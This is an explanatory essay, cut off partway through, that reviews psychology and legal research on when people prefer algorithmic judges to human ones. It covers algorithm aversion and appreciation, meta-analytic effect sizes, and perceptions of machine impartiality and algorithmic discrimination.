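# When people prefer algorithmic judges to human ones, and what this implies for deferring to AI

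## What it means to prefer an algorithmic judge, and how it is measured

An algorithmic judge is any automated system, from a scoring formula to a language model, that makes or recommends a decision about a person, such as whether they get a loan, a place in a clinical trial or a fine. Some people refuse to let such a system decide about them, and others ask for it. Psychologists and legal scholars have spent decades studying who prefers an algorithmic judge and when, and their answers depend a good deal on what they asked and whom they asked.

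In *Worse Than Human?*, the law professors Bambauer and Risch (2022) surveyed more than four thousand people in the United States. Some imagined applying for a $20,000 loan to buy a car, with a credit history that was "not perfect". In the scenario, the bank has randomly assigned the application either to an employee, who reviews it and decides from experience, or to a program, which decides from a fixed set of variables. The applicant can keep that decider or switch to the other. Other respondents faced the same choice over a coffee shop gift card, a clinical trial or a traffic ticket.

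When respondents knew nothing about either decider's accuracy and all else was equal, 65% wanted the human. Yet according to the professors' own summary for Brookings, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, 52.2% chose the algorithm over the whole survey, and 58.4% did in the loan scenario. Much of that difference comes from what respondents stood to gain. In some versions, the algorithm's loan cost 3% interest and the human's 5%, or the algorithm answered in two hours and the human in five days. The human was never cheaper or faster. When the algorithm offered a better price, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when prices were equal. The 52.2% figure is therefore an average over a set of offers that leaned towards the algorithm, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of people who like algorithms.

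### Two older questions

The research began in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the accuracy of two ways of predicting what a person will do or how a patient will fare. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts mentally, while in statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them. In all of the roughly 20 studies available to Meehl, the formula did as well as the professional or better (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

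Perhaps the oldest comparison dates from 1928 and covered 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many of these facts experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

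In 1996 Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians' judgment. The formula was clearly ahead in 64, the two were roughly level in another 64, and the clinician was ahead in 8. A clear lead meant something like 60% correct against 50%. In most of these studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. Most professionals still used their own judgment, and Grove and Meehl, who wrote as partisans in the dispute, thought some of them were behaving unethically. Their evidence doesn't cover everything judges do. A parole forecast can be checked against whether the person later offends, but much of what a court decides has no later event to check it against.

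Meehl asked which method predicts better, while the law professor Anthony D'Amato raised a question about power. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) boldly assumes that existing law settles every case and that a computer would leave no room for discretion. Juries would still find the facts. The program would then use multiple regression to compare those facts with the facts of all earlier cases, and print a number. The plaintiff would win if the number was above zero, and the defendant would win if it was below. A number near zero would mean the case was close.

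D'Amato wanted to start with preliminary matters, such as which court has jurisdiction or which state's law applies, because litigants spend large sums on them and a mistake does limited harm. A higher court could re-examine any result between −0.05 and 0.05. He thought criminal trials were the worst place to begin. He acknowledged that case law would stop developing and that people might feel dehumanised if computers ruled on the merits of their disputes. One benefit he listed was that law "might seem more impartial to the man on the street".

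He had no data on public opinion. His first assumption has also held up poorly. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) point out in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that law has not become fully determinable and probably won't. But his guess about public opinion doesn't depend on that assumption, and we can test it by asking people, as long as we are clear about what to ask.

### Advice, fairness, choice and authority

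Researchers who write that people "prefer" an algorithm may have measured how closely people follow its advice, how fair they find a procedure that uses it, whether they choose it to decide a case, or whether they would give it the authority to decide cases in general.

For advice there is a standard method. A participant makes an estimate, sees somebody else's, and then gives a final one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, use it to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice as a share of the distance between the two:

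weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a loan officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 40%, sees a program's estimate of 60%, and settles on 55%. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so the officer moved three quarters of the way toward the program's estimate. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. A few people move away from the advice, which Logg and colleagues count as 0, or overshoot it, which they count as 1. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

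A single weight shows little about attitudes to algorithms, because people discount advice from anybody. On average they move only 30–35% of the way towards it, though when the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, they would usually be more accurate if they moved halfway. A weight of 0.4 on a program's advice would therefore still show a preference for the program if the same people gave identical advice a weight of 0.3 when they thought it came from a person. To make this comparison, Logg and colleagues showed everyone the same numbers and changed only the label saying where they came from. The method is limited because it needs a numerical scale, which a yes-or-no ruling lacks, and because the person who takes the advice always makes the final decision.

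Fairness ratings come from another tradition, procedural justice research, which social psychologists Tom Tyler and E. Allan Lind did much to build. Procedural fairness is how fair people find the process behind a decision, apart from whether they like the result. The central claim, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, is that litigants who think the procedure was fair are more likely to recognise the court's authority and accept its ruling. Tyler argued more broadly that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair.

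Two features of a procedure, voice and justification, are especially relevant to machines. Voice is the chance to present one's side. People value it because it may change the outcome, but they also value it when it has little influence, because a hearing is a sign that they are seen as members of the community whose views count. A sham hearing doesn't work, because people have to feel heard. Justification means giving reasons for the decision, which reassures people that the decision-maker considered their arguments without bias. The people who want reasons are mostly those who lost, and specific reasons satisfy them better than vague ones.

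Chen and colleagues use the term "human-AI fairness gap" for the difference when people rate an algorithmic judge as less fair than a human one in the same case. If there is such a gap, this theory implies that people may be less likely to obey courts that automate. That worry seems reasonable, though it applies a finding about human authorities to machines. The theory also describes only perceptions of fairness, and a biased procedure can seem fair to everyone involved.

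A fairness rating also doesn't show which judge a person would choose. Suppose a woman reads about a program that decides on bail and rates the procedure 4 out of 7. We can't tell whether she would choose the program for her own hearing, because she hasn't rated a human judge and might give one a 3. If a second group reads the same story with a human judge and gives an average rating of 5, this shows that the label affects ratings, but still nobody has compared the two directly. People who do compare them care about more than fairness. A loan applicant may think the bank employee is fairer and still take the program's 3% loan over the employee's 5% one, and a guilty defendant may prefer a lenient judge to a fair one.

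Asking people to choose directly avoids this problem, but the result depends on the alternative they are offered. In several well-known experiments, participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues object that this choice confuses too little trust in the algorithm with too much trust in oneself. People can rarely choose themselves over an algorithmic judge anyway, since loan applicants, for example, can't rule on their own applications, so the relevant comparison is with another human. Differences in how preference is measured may also be enough to produce contradictory findings. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets noticed that studies of two kinds of forecasting task had reached opposite conclusions about how feedback affects preferences, and that studies of one kind had let people choose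 a forecast while studies of the other had measured how they took advice.

Delegation means giving a system the authority to decide, so that its output takes effect. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) describes it as a trade in which people give up control of the decision in exchange for better outcomes. An applicant who picks the program for one loan makes that trade once, for herself, and can still choose a human next time. A bank that replaces its loan officers with the program makes the trade for every customer, including those who would have switched to a human. Even if a large majority chose the program in a survey like Bambauer and Risch's, that would not show that people support the bank's arrangement, because every respondent in that survey could switch.

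Deference, as distinct from delegation, means accepting another's judgment in place of one's own without checking it independently. A judge who signs whatever a risk score suggests is deferring, even though the decision is formally the judge's. A bank can delegate small loans to a program and still do a good deal of checking by re-examining a sample of them every month. The weight of advice doesn't measure whether people check, so a score of 1 may come from an officer who checked the program's estimate and found it right or from one who accepted it without checking.

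### Who answers, and what the answer costs them

Bambauer and Risch put their respondents in the position of the person judged. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, ordinary citizens rated written accounts of court proceedings in which they had no stake, so their view was closer to a bystander's. Meehl's sceptical clinicians were in the position of the official or professional who would have to hand over part of the job.

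These people need not agree, because their interests differ. Someone who contests a traffic ticket wants to win, while a bystander with nothing at stake is freer to care about equal treatment. An official has a backlog and will have to answer for mistakes. Logg and colleagues found, for instance, that people who make forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. Evidence that the public accepts algorithmic judges therefore doesn't show that defendants accept them or that judges would use them.

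It also matters whether people's answers have consequences. The loan survey recorded stated preferences, or what people say they would want, since nobody in it got or lost a loan. The first experiment by Logg and colleagues measured revealed preferences, or what people choose when the choice has consequences. An accurate final estimate entered the participant in a raffle for $10, a small stake that still gave people a reason to use the advice they believed.

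The preferences people state can be unrelated to how they use advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice...*, had people forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in a second study they liked a combination of the two best. These preferences did not affect how far the advice moved their forecasts, which depended on how close the advice was to their own first view and how confident the advisor was relative to them. People may hold firmer views about who should judge *them* than about who should advise them on world events, but the result is still a reason not to treat a survey answer as a prediction of behaviour.

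Actual choices can also mislead as a measure of preference, because people tend to keep the option they were given. The loan survey and its companion scenarios assigned the starting option at random, and 62% of those who started with the algorithm kept it, while 42% of those who started with the human switched to it. The starting option therefore changed the share choosing the algorithm by 20 percentage points. A bank that made the algorithm its default might see most customers stay with it and wrongly conclude that they had all wanted it.

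### Aversion and appreciation

The two best-known terms in this research do not describe opposite ends of one scale. Algorithm aversion, in its strict sense, means choosing or trusting a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term when they asked why people use human forecasters instead of superior algorithms. By "algorithm" they meant any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, which includes Burgess's 1928 tally. Their experiments tested how people respond after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, but Logg and colleagues complain that later authors cite those experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

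Other papers use "aversion" more loosely. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) defines it as an unwillingness to accept advice or decisions from algorithms, whatever their quality. People may be unwilling because they believe the algorithm is less able, or because they simply dislike choosing one. Better information could correct that belief but might not change the dislike. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) applies the term to judging an algorithm's error more harshly than the same error by a human.

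Aversion is a mistake only in the strict sense, since it is sensible to prefer a human to a worse algorithm. Nobody can show that the 65% who wanted a human when they knew nothing about accuracy were averse in this sense. When no later event reveals which judge was right, it is hard to say whether the algorithm "performs at least as well" as the human.

Algorithm appreciation, a term Logg and colleagues introduced, means giving more weight to a judgment because it supposedly comes from an algorithm rather than a person. It compares how people weigh the same advice under two labels, regardless of how good the advice is. A person can therefore prefer algorithmic advice to other people's advice and still give it too little weight. Someone who gives a program's estimate a weight of 0.4, and would give the same estimate from a stranger 0.3, shows algorithm appreciation. But if the program is so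 much better than she is that a weight of 0.8 would serve her best, she is still trusting her own judgment over a better algorithm's.

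## Why experiments find both aversion to algorithms and a preference for them

The papers that introduced the terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" seem to contradict each other, mostly because their participants had seen different things and were given different choices. The rest of the conflict is real variation between kinds of decision, which two large reviews published in 2025 tried to explain.

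### People who have watched the algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In the first, participants played admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about a real student, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the student's success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

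Three of the four groups began with 15 practice cases. One made forecasts and then saw the true results, another saw only the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third saw both its own forecasts and the model's. The fourth group had no practice. Before the ten paid forecasts that followed, all participants chose whether their own or the model's would count for all ten. Each forecast that counted earned $1 if it came within five percentiles of the truth.

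Betting on the model was the better choice in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and nearly twice as large in a second task, ranking US states by number of departing air passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had watched both the model and a human, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. Watching a human make mistakes did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

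Participants' confidence changed in a similar way. In the first study, people with no practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had watched it rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after practising alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the studies, people who had watched the model were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most still bet on the human.

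Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. People without practice guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time. The bonuses in the first study imply that it did so about 18% of the time, and the participants about 14%, so anyone who watched 15 forecasts saw mostly misses. But people were wrong to judge human misses more leniently. Those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own put the model's success rate at 37% and their own at 32%, yet they were still among the least willing to bet on the model.

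The evidence was weaker in the first airline study, which had about 400 people. The drop among those who had seen the model do better could have been due to chance. The researchers repeated the study with more than 1,000 people and found a clear drop.

People may also resist an algorithm because they have no say over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told participants that a model for predicting pupils' maths results missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could use the model only by accepting its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment, some participants could adjust each forecast by only 2 percentiles, too little to matter much next to an average error of 17.5. Of these, 68% chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could change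 nothing.

People who could make small adjustments also forecast better, because more of them relied on the model. But in the airline task, people who could overrule ten of the model's twenty forecasts by any amount were no more accurate than people who had to use all of its forecasts or none. In these experiments, the person who adjusts the forecast is also the person who uses it. In court, a judge can depart from a risk score but the defendant can't, so the power to adjust scores might make officials more willing to use them without making the people they judge more willing to accept them.

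### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues did not show participants how accurate the algorithm had been. In their first experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The man weighed 164 pounds, and the estimate was the average of earlier participants' guesses. Half the participants read that it was an average of other people's guesses, and the other half read, also truthfully, that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. The researchers then tested more subjective judgments, such as how much a stranger would enjoy a date with someone.

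| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart position of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive a stranger would find someone | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The man's weight again, with one other participant as the human adviser | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The "algorithm" label added between 0.12 and 0.16 to the weight people gave the advice each time. Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, many recruited through a society for the study of judgment and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

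People still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, one group received a guess from a single random person and another received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved halfway towards the single guess and all the way to the algorithm's estimate. They moved 24% of the way towards the single guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate.

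The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgment, which also helps to explain the conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues. It was also weaker among experts. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 lay people and 70 US national security professionals, including whether Britain would start the formal process of leaving the European Union by a certain date. The lay people gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, which looks more like reluctance to take any advice than dislike of algorithms. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's. That comparison covers only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

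### How the two sets of experiments differ

Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues in one experiment, which makes it possible to separate the causes. They left out the practice rounds, so nobody had seen the model make a mistake. 66% of participants bet on the model when the alternative was their own forecast, compared with 88% when it was another participant's. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people trusted their own forecasts more than a stranger's. This supports Logg and colleagues' objection to experiments in which the only alternative to the algorithm is the participant's own judgment.

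But overconfidence can't explain the whole effect. In their last study, Dietvorst and colleagues also had people choose between the model and an anonymous earlier participant, and watching the model still made them less willing to bet on it. Seeing errors therefore reduces trust in an algorithm whether the alternative is one's own judgment or someone else's. The two teams agree about people who have seen no errors. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who skipped the practice in the earlier studies either preferred the model or were indifferent.

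The experiments also differed in how participants could respond. A bet is all or nothing, while someone who takes advice can move their estimate only part of the way toward it. A person who trusts an algorithm moderately might give its advice a weight of 0.4 and still refuse to let it determine their pay.

The kind of task also matters, but the difference is not simply between objective and subjective tasks. People gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting a stranger's romantic taste, which is highly subjective. There they were predicting someone else's taste, whereas Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people trusted their friends over recommendation software for books, films and jokes, and in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's.

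In both teams' experiments, participants used forecasts about other people or things and were not judged themselves. Someone who faces an algorithmic judge for the first time resembles the participants who chose the model most often, because they have not seen it make errors and the alternative is another person. But the decision is about their own life, and the other person is a trained judge or official. We need a wider range of studies to see how much these differences matter.

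### What an average effect of −0.21 means

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela combined two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI in *Not all AI is created equal* (2025). They collected 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average effect of d = −0.21. This measure, Cohen's d, puts results from different scales into a common unit:

d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) / standard deviation

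The standard deviation measures how much individual responses vary. Suppose people rate the fairness of a decision from 1 to 7, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. A d of −0.21 then means that the average rating is about 0.3 points lower for AI than for humans. If the ratings follow bell curves and we randomly pick one person who rated the AI and one who rated the human, the AI gets the higher rating about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A d of −0.21 does not mean that 21% of people object to AI, or that people prefer humans by 21 percentage points.

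The average aversion is small, but the effect varies widely between experiments. The team's online results, *Descriptive Statistics*, give a prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78, the range where the true effect in a comparable new experiment would probably fall. The low end is a strong preference for humans, and the high end is a strong preference for AI. The average alone is therefore not enough to predict with any confidence whether people in a particular court or benefits office will prefer humans or AI.

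The average d was −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.40 in social welfare, compared with −0.12 in business operations, though the first two averages come from just 28 and 15 results. When the human alternative was an expert, d was −0.27, but there was practically no difference between AI and a non-expert. The human advisers in the experiments by Logg and colleagues were mostly other participants, which may explain part of the appreciation for algorithms they found. Judges, recruiters and benefits officers count as experts, so people may not show the same appreciation when these are the alternative. AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) also did worse than AI with limited autonomy (−0.05).

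The average alone doesn't show that people are making a mistake. For 275 of the 440 results, Zehnle and colleagues recorded no comparison of how well the AI and the human performed, so these results can't show algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Better evidence of such aversion is the d of −0.23 where the two performed equally well, compared with −0.53 where the AI performed worse.

Aversion has also declined, from an average of −0.42 in work from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in work from 2020 on. In the later period, people's judgments of AI's competence and performance were no longer negative (d = 0.02), but their feelings about it (−0.17) and their behaviour (−0.19) still were. Perhaps people came to see AI as competent before they felt comfortable with it. Some of the decline could also come from researchers studying different tasks in later years. The articles end in 2023, so they are weak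 evidence about attitudes to the far more capable systems of 2026.

Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, but the separate comparisons in their online results support this only weakly. Aversion was somewhat smaller when participants had money at stake (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers measured actual behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23), though either difference could be due to chance. It was slightly larger in field settings (−0.25), based on only 21 results. This evidence is too weak to predict that people's objections will fade once a court or agency introduces a system.

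### Capability and personal treatment

The other review of 2025, *AI aversion or appreciation?* by Qin and colleagues, proposes that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't need personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human. The researchers call this the capability–personalization framework and tested it on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting and how much the task called for personal treatment, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*.

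People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans everywhere else (d = −0.50). The theory therefore explains why better technology might not be enough to make people prefer AI. MIT Sloan gives the example of diagnosing skin cancer, where AI has proved at least as good as people but patients want someone to consider their particular case. People tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales, where that concern doesn't arise.

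The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* shows that this pattern held when the researchers divided the settings differently, at the median rating on each dimension. The effect was 0.20 where both conditions held and between −0.36 and −0.70 in the three other combinations. The researchers also rated tasks by how analytical and how emotional they were, but no combination using these ratings predicted appreciation. Capability and personal treatment therefore seem to explain the results better than a contrast between logic and emotion.

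But the two conditions don't reliably predict individual cases. With the median split, even where both held, the range expected to contain 80% of new effects ran from −0.26 to 0.66. The ratings also came from coders, not from the participants whose preferences they were meant to explain, and a task that seems routine to a coder may feel personal to whoever it affects. Co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that the team doesn't claim these are the only two dimensions that matter.

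The two reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found robots among the least popular forms of AI (d = −0.83, from 13 results). Algorithmic judges don't need bodies, so this disagreement matters little here, but it shows how much such findings vary with the studies that reviewers collect. Both reviews found that people respond less favourably to AI when the same people respond to both a human and an AI than when separate groups respond to one each. A defendant offered a choice between a human and an algorithmic judge would be making that kind of direct comparison.

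In a third review, *From Tools to Agents* (2025), Li, Lai and Wang covered 287 results from over 119,000 people. They too found that an AI's capability affects acceptance, as do its role and the breadth of its expertise.

### A fine, a sentence, a benefit claim and a job interview

A speeding fine probably comes closest to meeting both conditions. If a camera records the speed and a table sets the penalty, a machine can plausibly do the job better than an official, and there is little to personalise. But a driver with an excuse, such as rushing an injured child to hospital, wants the decision-maker to consider the circumstances and may doubt that a program can. People might therefore prefer an algorithm to issue the fine but a human to hear the appeal.

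Criminal sentencing hardly meets the second condition, because defendants expect the court to consider their history, their remorse and what prison would do to their family. It may not meet the first either, because people might accept that a formula predicts reoffending better than a judge does and still not think it is better at deciding what punishment somebody deserves. Qin and colleagues' theory therefore suggests that people will be averse to algorithmic sentencing. The −0.45 that Zehnle and colleagues found for law and public safety is consistent with this, although that category covers much more than sentencing.

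A benefit claim can contain both kinds of task. Checking whether a claimant's income is below a limit mainly requires accuracy, while deciding whether a back injury prevents someone from working requires attention to that person's body and job. We expect people to welcome an algorithm much more for the income check than for the medical question. The average of −0.40 for social welfare can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate the two kinds of task.

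MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see screening and ranking job applications as an impersonal task that AI does better, while applicants see the same process as very personal. An employer that consults only its recruiters could mistakenly conclude that people are happy with the system. Lu suggests that applicants want a human recruiter who can see them as distinct from other people. But an applicant who expects the recruiter to be prejudiced may not want to be seen that way, and the two conditions barely account for the belief that a machine would be more neutral.

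### When surveys ask people to choose

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists several causes of aversion that the reviews can't separate: a desire for agency, moral or emotional discomfort, a belief that human experts have special knowledge, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and less forgiveness for an algorithm's errors than for a human's.

These causes call for different responses. The desire for agency explains why someone might plan their own holiday or choose their own investments, but, as Sunstein and Gaffe note, it concerns a choice between an algorithm and oneself. It can't explain why a defendant would want a human judge, since the defendant doesn't get to decide either way. People who find choosing stressful may instead be glad to leave it to an algorithm. Information should reduce aversion that comes from ignorance. It may not reduce moral discomfort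 if people think that only a human should decide whether someone goes to jail. Sunstein and Gaffe hope that strong data on performance could reduce even this discomfort, but they worry that people may reject algorithms most firmly in the serious decisions where a better algorithm would do the most good.

*In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports surveys in which people were about equally divided when simply asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings. An earlier version of the work, *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), reports a large shift towards the algorithm after people read a very brief account of the data it uses.

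A broader survey, *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025), gave ten scenarios to nationally representative samples in six countries. A strong majority in every country preferred a human, in contrast to the even split. Most of the scenarios involved serious risks, which may account for part of the difference. The national samples make this survey the better guide to public opinion on serious decisions, but its results may not apply to minor ones, such as issuing a parking permit.

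Bambauer and Risch reached the opposite conclusion, that consumers often prefer an algorithm, largely because many of their offers favoured the algorithm. Without such an advantage, their respondents leaned towards humans, much as Kaiser and colleagues' did. Information about accuracy changed this only a little. When both error rates were unknown, 65% chose the human, compared with 60% when respondents read that both rates were low and 64% when they read that both were high. The last two figures are closer to strict aversion, since these respondents had no reason to think the algorithm less accurate. Bambauer and Risch deliberately left out criminal sentencing, where they thought such trade-offs might be unacceptable.

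An average can also hide how firmly people hold their views. If half the public would always choose a human and the other half would always choose an algorithm, the average would show no preference, just as it would if nobody cared. Sunstein and Reisch report that at least a third of people in the groups they tested seemed to have a clear preference, for one or the other, that brief information did not change. A court that published its algorithm's accuracy might therefore persuade many people, but whichever judge it chose, a large minority might still object.

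## Why people think machines are impartial

People who choose an algorithmic judge often say they do so because a machine won't take sides. Perceived impartiality is the belief that a decision-maker has no stake in the outcome, no prejudice and no favourites, whether or not the belief is true. People also tend to think that a machine applies the same rule to everyone and can't be charmed or pressured. Some of these beliefs may be true of a particular machine while others are false.

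A bank's loan program gains nothing from approving or refusing an applicant, whereas an employee may earn a commission. But the bank has a stake in the decision, and it can set the program to refuse more people. The program doesn't dislike anybody, though it may have been trained on the decisions of employees who did. If it uses a fixed formula, two applicants with identical details get the same answer. Applicants can't charm it, although they may find out which answers raise their score. If the bank instead uses a language model to read covering letters, flattering wording might affect the result. Researchers have also measured other biases in such models.

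The hope for an impartial judge is older than computers. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) connects this hope with the sociologist Max Weber, who saw officials deciding "without regard for persons" as a benefit of bureaucracy.

### Calling the machine impartial and choosing the human

Researchers asked 119 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced HR manager would decide whether to hire them, and at the other, an AI program would. On average, people rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the manager is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). Yet 77% wanted the manager to make the decision.

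They also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job, which may be part of the reason. Of the minority who chose the AI, 93% said they did so because it would be less biased. One person who chose the manager complained that a machine wouldn't take their charm into account. For the same reason, a machine appeals to people who expect the other applicants to be more charming than they are.

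In a second experiment, the same team told 369 people that the human decider preferred people with certain characteristics, such as a particular race or social class, while the program ignored those characteristics. The decisions concerned jobs, layoffs, university places and loans. When participants had the preferred characteristics, 63% chose the human. When they lacked them, only 19% did. When they didn't know whether the bias would help or hurt them, 37% did.

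People in this experiment wanted impartiality mostly when partiality might hurt them. The 63% who chose the program under uncertainty may have cared about fairness or may just have wanted to avoid risk. Because the scenario stated that the program had no demographic preferences, the results measure how much people want an impartial judge, but not whether they would believe that a real program is one.

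A third experiment gave no such assurance. About 320 people imagined that they were retail managers applying for a new job, and that their industry either respected them or looked down on them. Of those who imagined low status, 41% wanted an AI interviewer, compared with 19% of those who imagined high status. Expecting disrespect from humans roughly doubled the share who wanted AI, but most people in both groups still chose the human.

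### Discrimination without a prejudiced person

In *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, Jago and Laurin (2022) found over seven studies that people assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do, because they think algorithms are more accurate and less emotional. People reasonably think that a program without emotions won't reject someone out of dislike, but it can still learn to reject the same people from the past decisions of humans who disliked them.

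Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested how people react when they learn that a machine has discriminated. Participants read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An outside audit had traced this to the first stage of hiring, where each application was rated from one to five stars and women systematically received fewer. Half the participants read that an HR specialist gave the ratings, and the other half read that a self-learning algorithm did. The story is based on a real case. Amazon developed a CV-screening program and found that it penalised applicants for things like the name of a women's college. Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it.

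| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Algorithm | HR specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| Objective | 51 | 25 |
| Motivated by prejudice | 54 | 72 |
| Participants' outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |

The first three rows come from 230 Americans and the last from 770 others. Most participants accepted that the algorithm had discriminated. Their answers differed more between the two versions on motive and objectivity, even though the audit had found the same pattern of ratings in both. People were still outraged by the algorithm's discrimination, with an average rating of 61, and many attributed some prejudice to it.

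The difference in outrage is probably modest. Among the first 240 people, it could have been due to chance, so the researchers announced they would add participants, and the larger sample showed a clear difference. They found the same pattern in five more studies covering discrimination by race and age as well as gender. The difference ranged from d = 0.80 in a study of 122 people to d = 0.26 in one of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population. The second estimate is more reliable because that study was much larger.

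Statistically, the gap in perceived prejudice accounted for the whole gap in outrage. This makes sense if people get angry at bad motives and find it hard to see any in software. But participants answered the questions about prejudice just before those about outrage, which may have strengthened the connection between their answers. In other studies in the series, people were also less likely to find a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated, and they gave a company less credit when its algorithm reduced gender inequality.

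Weaker outrage matters because outrage leads people to boycott companies and demand changes. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, also report that people think algorithms are more likely than humans to treat everyone equally, and that this belief made participants more willing to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory. For example, if a program rejects more women than men and you are sure it isn't biased, you may conclude that the women were less suitable.

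*A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by the psychologists Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder with 310 people, mostly students in Switzerland. Participants read about a bank employee and an AI system that both gave lower ratings to loan applicants with foreign-sounding names. They were less outraged by the AI. Some also read that the AI had learned from decades of lending records, from a time when people with migration backgrounds earned less and banks considered them less creditworthy. This explanation made them even more forgiving, although the applicants still received lower ratings. A bank that explains its algorithm's bias, as regulators may want it to, could therefore face less pressure to correct it.

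General information about how algorithms learn may not have this effect. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) reports a hiring experiment with 716 people in which explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions did not change participants' views. People may find such information more relevant when it explains a particular case of discrimination.

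Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. This is compatible with people being less outraged by the algorithm, since they can believe that nobody at the agency was hateful and still expect the agency to answer for the result. It fits less well with what Bigman and colleagues found about legal liability, though they asked about a private company. The Dutch respondents assigned more responsibility to an agency that had developed the algorithm itself, so an agency might reduce its blame by buying one from a supplier.

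### Choosing a machine to divide real money

Most of these experiments used imaginary decisions. Chugunova and Luhan instead had people choose who would divide money they had earned. Their 192 players, nearly all students from a pool at the University of Hamburg, earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence test question, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired the players, and a third party could leave each pair's tokens as they were, split them equally or give them all to one player.

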